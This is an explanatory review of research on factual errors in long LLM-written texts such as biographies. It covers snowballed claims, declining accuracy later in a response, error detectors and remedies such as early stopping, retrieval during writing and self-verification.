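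All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than in one combined response. For almost every model, the separate and combined answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the questions. On most of the others, the model was right when it answered separately but wrong in the combined response. A short-answer test would have scored the model as knowing these facts.

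The study also reports, as its most critical finding, that models were wrong in both formats more often than they were right in both. This must be true of any model whose accuracy averages below 50% across the two formats, because the share of questions it gets right both times minus the share it gets wrong both times equals the sum of its two accuracies minus one. The finding therefore adds nothing to the accuracy figures.

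In the combined responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. The study's main chart covers only these responses. Plotting the separate answers in the same order would show how much of the decline comes from harder questions.

Accuracy also fell from 45% when the previous answer was right to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, which the study links to snowballing. This comparison is weak evidence that one error caused the next, because it mixes easy and obscure topics, and because three wrong answers in a row can occur only before the fourth or fifth question, where accuracy was lower anyway.

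The study looked for a cause by switching off components of four small Qwen models one at a time and recording which ones each answer depended on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two formats was 0.32 when both answers were right and 0.27 when only one was. A model may therefore use somewhat different components to recall a fact in a longer response. Some of the difference could also come from the different words in right and wrong answers.

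### Snowballed claims count as knowledge

Short-answer tests are most misleading about snowballed claims. By definition, the model identifies a snowballed claim as false when asked about it in a fresh session, so it would answer the same point correctly on a short-answer test. GPT-4 would have scored high on a test of the false claims it made in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with questions such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677.

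Testing a model on whether 9677 is prime would catch the original error but not the false claims that follow it. Adding more short questions wouldn't help, because the model makes these claims only when justifying a wrong answer it has already given.

Short questions are more useful when they are about claims the model has just made in a long response, because they can then help separate errors the model identifies from those it doesn't.

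### Can models judge their own claims one at a time?

Tu and colleagues split each model's biographies into atomic claims and asked the same model about each one. They defined two scores:

- Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
- Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

Varga's biography has seven supported claims and three unsupported ones. If the model accepts six of the seven and rejects two of the three, its Self-Known is 86% and its Self-Unknown is 67%.

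Self-Unknown is an upper limit on the share of a model's unsupported claims that can come from snowballing, because a claim that the model still accepts in a fresh session doesn't count as snowballed. If a model's Self-Unknown is 40%, at most 40% of its unsupported claims can come from snowballing.

Tu and colleagues tried three question formats on ChatGPT's human-checked biographies.

| Format | What the model receives | Possible answers |
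|---|---|---|
| Direct | The claim that Lanny Flaherty is American | True, false |
| Question and answer | A question about his nationality and the proposed answer "American" | True, false |
| Question and answer with a third option | The same question and proposed answer | True, false, none of the above |

The first two formats gave similar results. With the third, ChatGPT rejected many supported claims that it had accepted in the second, more often when the claims came from later in a biography. It did this for almost no unsupported claims. Tu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was less confident about later claims even when they were true, which would fit facts exhaustion.

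Vague questions could produce the same pattern. A claim from late in a biography may depend on earlier sentences, and a question such as "Which medal did she win?" makes little sense without them. A model that knows the fact could then reasonably answer "None of the above." Tu and colleagues added that option partly to deal with vague questions.

They used the third format for newer models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Self-Known averaged only around 50% in the strongest of these models. Both scores stayed almost level from the start of a biography to the end, while the number of unsupported claims increased. Testing only how well the models judged single claims would have shown little sign of this increase.

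Scores can stay level while later claims become less reliable, because each score covers only claims already known to be true or only claims known to be false. For example, if a model always accepts 70% of its true claims and rejects 60% of its false ones, both scores stay the same even if precision falls from 90% to 60%.

### A formula that links self-judgement to precision

Tu and colleagues also derived a formula for estimating precision from the two scores. Let *p* be factual precision, *s* Self-Known and *u* Self-Unknown. The model accepts a share *s* of its true claims and a share 1 − *u* of its false ones, so the share of all claims it accepts is

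$$A = p\,s + (1-p)(1-u)$$

Now suppose that the model accepts exactly as many claims as are true, so that *A* = *p*. Rearranging gives

$$p(1-s) = (1-p)(1-u)$$

$$p = \frac{1-u}{2-s-u}$$

The middle line means that the model rejects as many true claims as it accepts false ones. In the example above, the model rejects one true claim about Varga and accepts one false claim. These mistakes cancel, so the formula gives the correct precision of 70%.

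Without this balance, the formula can be badly wrong. A model that accepts every claim has a Self-Known of 100% and a Self-Unknown of 0%, so its estimated precision is 100% no matter how many of its claims are false. If the model in the example improved its judgments by rejecting all three false claims, the estimate would drop from 70% to 0%. With a Self-Known of 50%, the estimate can't exceed two-thirds.

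Tu and colleagues call the assumption an absence of overconfidence and acknowledge that the formula fails without it. For ChatGPT, the estimates closely matched the human labels at each relative position, so its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must have roughly balanced each other.

A higher Self-Unknown also tended to go with lower precision. A model that knows little about a person may reject more claims of every kind, which raises its Self-Unknown and lowers its Self-Known, so the correlation doesn't mean that recognising errors makes a model less accurate.

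### Averages over long responses can hide position too

An average score alone doesn't reveal either effect in a long response. The next table compares two invented responses of 20 claims each.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 3, 8, 13 and 18 | 17, 18, 19 and 20 |
| Factual precision | 80% | 80% |
| Error count | 4 | 4 |
| Error rate in claims 1 to 10 | 20% | 0% |
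| Error rate in claims 11 to 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Error rate after a supported claim | 27% | 6% |
| Error rate after an unsupported claim | 0% | 100% |

The two responses have the same precision and error count, and therefore the same F1@K. But a reader who checked the first ten claims would find two errors in A and none in B, and might therefore trust the rest of B.

Even the lower rows don't show why B goes wrong. The model may have run out of facts after claim 16, or the error in claim 17 may have caused the other three.

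### Do error detectors work on long text?

Some software tries to detect a model's errors without looking anything up, often by measuring the model's uncertainty. One common measure is semantic entropy. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. High entropy means that the answers differ in meaning, which suggests that the model is guessing.

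Obeso and colleagues tested a version of semantic entropy adapted for long text, alongside other detectors. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing would give 0.5. The short answers respond to trivia questions, and the items in the long responses are mostly names, dates and similar details.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Llama 3.3 70B, short | Llama 3.3 70B, long |
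|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

All three detectors did worse on long text. The probe, which reads the model's internal activations, lost the least, and its training data included long responses. In a separate test, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. A detector's performance on short answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work on a biography.

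The size of the drop is uncertain because the long responses had less reliable labels. Claude labelled them using web search. In a test, it found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items. If its labels on real responses were that noisy, and a quarter to a half of the items were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.8. The probes scored higher, so either the labels on real responses were more accurate or the probes had partly learned Claude's labelling habits.

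A detector can also do well on short answers for reasons that don't carry over to long text. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers to short questions tend to be longer than right ones. Averaging the length of ten sampled answers gave an AUC of 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. For Mistral, length did better than Eigenscore (0.69), a more elaborate method that uses the model's internal states. The study counted refusals as hallucinations, and refusals are usually longer than correct short answers, which may explain part of the result.

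All claims in a long response share that response's length, so length can't help identify which ones are wrong. A detector that gets some of its accuracy from answer length would lose that advantage. Eigenscore is a likely example, since its scores correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

### Are errors that follow other errors harder to detect?

Chakrabarti compared the first error in a run of consecutive errors with the ones directly after it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later errors. The later errors were nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858), so a detector that missed them would miss most errors.

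The method uses 25 responses that the same model wrote to the same prompt. Another program decides whether each response supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the entropy depends on how evenly the responses fall into these three categories. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy averaged 0.255 nats for first errors and 0.167 nats for the errors after them (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A claim has an entropy of 0.168 nats if 24 of the 25 responses fall into one category and one falls into another.

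Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean the model keeps repeating the false claim. If Varga's biography contained an invented detail that none of the other responses mentioned, all 25 would be neutral toward it and the entropy would be zero. Later claims in a run may be more obscure, which could explain the lower scores even if the earlier error had no effect.

The comparison also covers only false claims, but a detector has to separate false claims from true ones. Lower scores on false claims therefore matter less if true claims at the same point also score lower. Chakrabarti presents the result as evidence about the mechanism and doesn't claim to have ranked detectors.

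Next-token entropy showed a similar pattern around the first error in a response. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.57 nats just before the error to 1.39 at the error's first token, then fell to 0.63. An uncertainty-based detector might therefore flag the start of the error but miss the text after it. The same rise and fall could occur at the start of any name or date, true or false, because the first token is often the hardest to predict.

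Later claims aren't always harder for detectors. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) grouped responses into short, medium and long, and measured detection by claim position. It found no drop in detector performance at later positions and no systematic rise in errors towards the end. The short responses had at most six claims and the medium ones at most twelve, which may be too few for a model to run out of well-known facts. The long group was too small to show significant differences between detectors.

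### What should an evaluation report?

Evaluators should request responses about the same subjects at several fixed lengths, such as 100, 200 and 500 words. Zhao and colleagues found that precision fell as the requested length increased, so without fixed lengths a model could appear more accurate by writing less. Evaluators should also report the number of claims and refusals at each length, because models that follow the same word limit can make different numbers of claims.

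At each response length, the evaluation should report the error rate by both absolute and relative position. Comparing the tenth claim in 200-word and 500-word responses can help separate their effects. If that claim is wrong more often in the shorter responses, being near the end may matter in itself.

Error counts belong next to precision, because a reader who has to correct a text needs to know how many mistakes it contains.

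The evaluation should show whether errors cluster by reporting the error rate after a supported claim and after an unsupported one, as Chakrabarti does, not only the ratio of the two rates. The calculation also needs to account for differences between subjects.

Measuring error rates by position and response length takes far more data than measuring a single average. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 claims at each of the two positions, assuming independent claims, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each response provides only one claim at a given position, so comparing the first and tenth claims would take about 680 responses at each length. Grouping neighbouring positions reduces the number of responses needed, but less than proportionally, because claims in the same response tend to be right or wrong together.

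## What reduces late errors and snowballing, and at what cost?

Several methods make long responses more accurate, but many do so partly by shortening the response or giving the model facts it didn't have. If late errors occur because the model is running out of well-known facts, it can stop earlier, leave out uncertain claims, or look things up. If earlier errors are causing later ones, software can delete a false claim before the model builds on it. Most studies scored only the whole response, so they don't show whether a method reduces late errors in particular.

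### Stopping early

Spataru and colleagues tried to end each biography before Llama 2 70B started to go wrong. Their simplest rule ended the text once the end-of-response token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Another rule used the model's consistency. The model wrote three more biographies of the same person, *B*<sub>1</sub> to *B*<sub>3</sub>. For each sentence *s* of the original, the software found the most similar sentence in each of the three and calculated

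$$u(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max_{s' \in B_j} \text{similarity}(s, s')$$

A high *u* means the other biographies contain nothing very similar to the sentence. The software cut the text before the first sentence whose *u* exceeded the opening sentence's by more than a chosen percentage. If the opening sentence of Ilse Varga's biography had a *u* of 0.10 and the threshold was 50%, the text would end before the first sentence with a *u* above 0.15.

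The next table includes these rules and two other methods from the same study. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Stop at end token in top five | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Stop when *u* rises by 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 11.4 | 6.2 |
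| Stop when *u* rises by 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Stop when *u* rises by 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Best of five sentences | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Best of five, stop when *u* rises by 50% | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited questions to another model | 19.4 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 8.8 |

The 50% threshold raised precision by 23 points but removed more than half of the supported claims, and about a third of all the claims it removed were true.

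None of this gives the model more knowledge. If accuracy declines through a biography, cutting every text after 13 claims would also raise precision. The end-token rule kept about as many claims as the 50% threshold and reached 58% precision, so using consistency to choose the stopping point added about ten percentage points. Some of that gain could come from cutting some biographies more than others. The precision figures pool claims from all 500 biographies, so a rule that shortens texts about obscure people more than texts about famous people would score better even if accuracy never changed within a text.

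Stopping at the true drift point requires knowing which claims are wrong, so it is only a benchmark. Spataru and colleagues call it a theoretical upper bound on accuracy, but one of their variants beat it. That variant used a fixed limit on *u* and deleted the whole biography if the opening sentence exceeded it. It reached 88.7% precision and left 272 of the 500 biographies empty. With a stricter limit, precision rose to 92.9% and 493 were empty. FActScore excludes empty responses, so leaving biographies empty doesn't lower a method's score.

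After the cuts, the study's recalculated drift score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 with the 50% threshold, but the study didn't plot errors by position. The drop is weak evidence of a remedy for late errors, since cutting off the inaccurate end of a text usually lowers the score.

The end-token rule halved the computation, whereas the consistency rule needed about nine times as much as writing one biography. On 5,000 Wikipedia-style articles on varied topics, the end-token rule raised one measure of agreement with the real article from 30.9 to 36.6 but lowered another from 19.5 to 12.7.

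### Choosing between sentences, and asking another model

In the "best of five" method, Llama wrote five versions of each next sentence, and the software kept the one with the lowest *u* that wasn't already in the text. Precision rose by nearly nine points. The improvement doesn't come from saying less, because the average biography gained about two supported claims while losing more than five unsupported ones. This suggests that Llama could recall more about these people than a single draft showed.

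The method took roughly 40 times the computation of an ordinary biography. The drift score fell only from 0.78 to 0.75, so there is little sign that the method helped late claims more than early ones. Combining it with the 50% threshold gave about the same precision as early stopping alone but kept more supported claims per biography, 11.5 instead of 9.1.

Spataru and colleagues also tested whether outside information could make a drifting model accurate again. Llama could write a question in the middle of its text, and Atlas, a smaller model with access to retrieved documents, answered it. With one question per biography, precision was 43.9%, slightly worse than with none. With unlimited questions it reached 54.4%, but 54 of the 500 biographies contained no facts. Early stopping with the 70% threshold produced texts of similar length that were ten points more accurate.

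Llama 2 asked many unnecessary questions and didn't cope with Atlas's mistakes. It also started to write about the question-asking system. These failures are weak evidence about newer models, because Llama 2's prompt had only one example of how to use the tool, while developers now train models to use tools.

### Keeping doubtful claims out of the answer

A reasoning model writes a draft before its answer, where it can consider facts that it may leave out of the answer. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) trains models to label each step of the draft as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps, a method it calls calibration-aware generation.

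To make the training examples, a model reasoned about and answered 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum. VeriScore checked the claims in each reasoning step against search results, and a step counted as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. A threshold of 40% to 50% worked best. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to remove or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then learned to produce both the reliability labels and the more cautious answers by itself.

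| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, five test sets | 60.2% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 72.5% |
| Recall, five test sets | 79.4% | 73.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Precision, biographies | 30.7% | 45.6% | 35.8% | 48.4% |
| Recall, biographies | 65.2% | 57.9% | 64.4% | 67.1% |

Across three Qwen3 models, answers became 56% to 63% shorter, yet recall fell only slightly. This may be partly because recall reaches its maximum at *K* supported claims. If *K* is 30, an answer that goes from 60 supported claims to 30 still has 100% recall. The shorter answers may also contain less padding.

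Shortening can't explain all of the improvement, though, because Qwen3-14B's recall on biographies rose slightly, so at least some of them must have contained more supported claims than before. The labels also seem to matter. Training Qwen3-14B on the cautious answers without the labels raised its combined score for precision and recall on biographies from 43.5 to 48.1, while including the labels raised it to 54.7. When the researchers switched some labels from unreliable to reliable in another test, the answers became longer.

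VeriScore supplied the training labels and also graded the results, so the models may partly have learned what scores well on it. Removing doubtful claims should help most where they are most common, which in biographies is probably near the end, but the paper can't confirm this because it doesn't report results by position.

Training a model to refuse whole questions did much worse under the same scoring. Qwen3-8B's average combined score fell from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal scores zero. On biographies, retrieval had a far larger effect than calibration training. Retrieval alone raised Qwen3-14B's score from 43.5 to 87.6, and adding calibration training raised it to 89.9.

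### Writing a long summary in parts

Yang and colleagues are the only ones among these studies to compare remedies by position. They had Llama 3.1 8B write long summaries of Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens and tested four changes:

- BooookScore summarises chunks of the article separately and then merges the partial summaries.
- MInference uses sparse attention, which skips many of the links between tokens to process long inputs faster.
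- LongWriter is a version of Llama with further training on long outputs.
- AdaCAD is a decoding method that favours tokens the document makes more likely.

In the next table, the gap is the same sensitivity measure as before, and the mean is calculated from the five scores.

| Method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 0.722 |
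| BooookScore | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.766 |
| MInference | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 | 0.746 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.752 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 | 0.766 |

BooookScore and AdaCAD have the same mean score, although BooookScore has the smallest gap and AdaCAD the largest. AdaCAD's gap grew because the first four parts improved while the last stayed the same, so no part of its summaries is less faithful than in Llama's own. A summary that scored 0.64 throughout would have a gap of zero but would be worse than all five.

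The gap can also miss a decline that starts before the last part. LongWriter has a smaller gap than Llama alone, but its score falls more from the first part to the last (0.15, compared with 0.10). Its fourth part has the lowest score in the table, which lowers the average that the last part is compared with and so makes the gap smaller.

BooookScore raises faithfulness at the end of the summary, where it was lowest, from 0.64 to 0.75, with almost no loss at the start. Each partial summary covers a short stretch of the article, so the model has less of its own text in the context and is less likely to run out of material. The comparison doesn't show which of these matters. Yang and colleagues point out that the method avoids the problem of writing a long text directly from a long input rather than solving it. A merged summary could also repeat itself or miss connections between chunks, which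 a faithfulness score wouldn't detect.

These results cover one small model and one input length. They also may not apply to writing from memory, where dividing a biography into sections gives the model no new facts about the person.

### Looking facts up while writing

Retrieval before writing can't cover everything a model will claim. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Ewe, a system that pauses the model as it writes. After the model completes a new sentence, Ewe searches for relevant passages and, at longer intervals, runs a fact-checker. If the checker finds a false claim, Ewe stores the correct information, deletes the sentence and has the model write it again.

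Suppose the model writes that Varga studied in Vienna. Ewe would find that she studied in Budapest and remove the sentence before the model could name a Viennese professor. This addresses both proposed causes of late errors, since the model gets new facts and the false claim is removed from its context. Context trimming also removes mistakes, but it discards correct text too.

Ewe stores information in a fixed number of memory units and replaces the oldest when a new one arrives. The model processes each unit separately, so Ewe can replace one without reprocessing the text written so far. Precision fell when Ewe had many units, probably because outdated passages stayed in memory too long.

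The next table gives VeriScore's combined score for precision and recall with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Retrieval before writing | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |

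Ewe scored highest on all four sets of prompts, but ordinary retrieval accounts for much of the improvement. On LongFact, ordinary retrieval before writing added 8.4 points and Ewe added another 3.2. On biographies, Ewe added 5.9 points beyond retrieval. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Ewe beat ordinary retrieval by less than two points on every set. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smaller model uses the feedback less well and may replace one false sentence with another.

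Readers don't seem to lose much when a model uses Ewe. As a judge, GPT-4o preferred Ewe's responses to those of the unaided 70B model about half the time, compared with 37% to 49% for ordinary retrieval. Ewe does require extra computation to search and check repeatedly and to rewrite some sentences. Chen and colleagues describe Ewe as not much slower than other systems that retrieve repeatedly, but those are already slower than plain generation.

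Ewe's fact-checker uses VeriScore's own models, so a higher VeriScore could simply mean that Ewe had removed whatever VeriScore penalises. A small human check, with 95 usable judgements, found no sign of this. People agreed with VeriScore about as well on Ewe's sentences (kappa 0.65) as on those from ordinary retrieval (0.61).

All of these scores are for whole responses, so they don't show whether Ewe reduces the rise in errors later in a response, or whether deleting false sentences helps beyond supplying the right facts. Giving the model the same corrections but leaving its false sentences in place could test the effect of deletion.

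### Checking claims away from the draft

A model can also check its own work in a fresh context. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model write a draft and then list questions about the facts in it. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the model answers these questions without the draft in its context, compares the answers with the draft, and revises. For example, it might answer the question of where Varga studied without seeing that the draft says Vienna.

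Checking claims in a separate session closely resembles the test that Zhang and colleagues devised for snowballed claims, so it should work well against snowballing. If the model rejects a false claim in the new session, it can remove that claim from the draft. Step-by-step prompting is meant to prevent the first wrong answer, whereas separate checking is meant to catch the false support that follows. Separate checking can't catch an error that the model also accepts in a new session, which is a serious limit if late claims are wrong because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

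In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Chain-of-Verification lowered the 70B model's combined score on three of the four sets. It lowered the 8B model's score on all four, including a drop from 63.1 to 44.1 on LongFact. They report that precision was high but responses were often shorter, which reduced recall. The combined score therefore understates the method's value to someone who mainly wants fewer errors, though that reader would also need to know how many true claims it removed. The results don't break errors down by position or separate snowballed claims from others.

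### Flagging false details as they appear

Looking up every claim is slow, so some researchers try to detect errors from the model's internal activations. Obeso and colleagues designed probes to look for false names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They chose these because they have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a checker usually needs a full sentence to extract a claim.

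For each token *i*, the probe takes the activations *h<sub>i</sub>* from a layer near the end of the model and calculates a probability that the token belongs to a false detail:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits, so averaging over the phrase could hide it.

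The probe adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway. Also making small adjustments to the model's weights raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.90 on long responses by Llama 3.3 70B. Those adjustments can change what the model writes, so the training includes a penalty to limit this. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection of false details.

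Detecting false details doesn't make a response more accurate until something acts on the result. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 might, for example, catch 80% of false details while flagging 17% of true ones. If 25 of 100 details were false, deleting everything flagged would leave about 62 true details and five false ones. Precision would rise from 75% to 93%, but the deletions would also remove about 13 true details. Like cutting off the end, this makes the response say less, but it removes details more selectively.

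Obeso and colleagues demonstrated a system that declines to answer when the probe detects a high risk of hallucination. The AUC combines details from all positions, so a probe with a good overall AUC could still be weaker near the end of a response.

### Training a model to go back

Yang and Jia's training made Llama retract most of its wrong answers, but each answer was a single name. Nobody appears to have published results for similar training on long factual prose.

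The closest method for longer text works on image descriptions. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) trains a vision-language model to mark phrases as confident or unconfident. If the probability of the unconfident marker passes a threshold as the model writes, the software goes back to an earlier point and has the model write the passage again, sometimes with a reworded prompt. After a set number of failed attempts, the user receives the text with a warning that it may contain an uncorrected hallucination.

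Backtracking removes the false phrase from the context, whereas a written retraction leaves it there. But a second attempt helps only if the model can produce something better. A model that doesn't know where Varga studied may replace Vienna with another wrong city, such as Prague.

A test on biographies would need to count how often the model withdraws true claims as well as false ones. Suppose a biography has 40 claims, four of them false, and the model withdraws 85% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. On average, it would withdraw 3.4 false claims and 3.6 true ones, so just over half of its withdrawals would be mistakes. That share could differ between the start and end of a biography, because false claims are usually more common later on.
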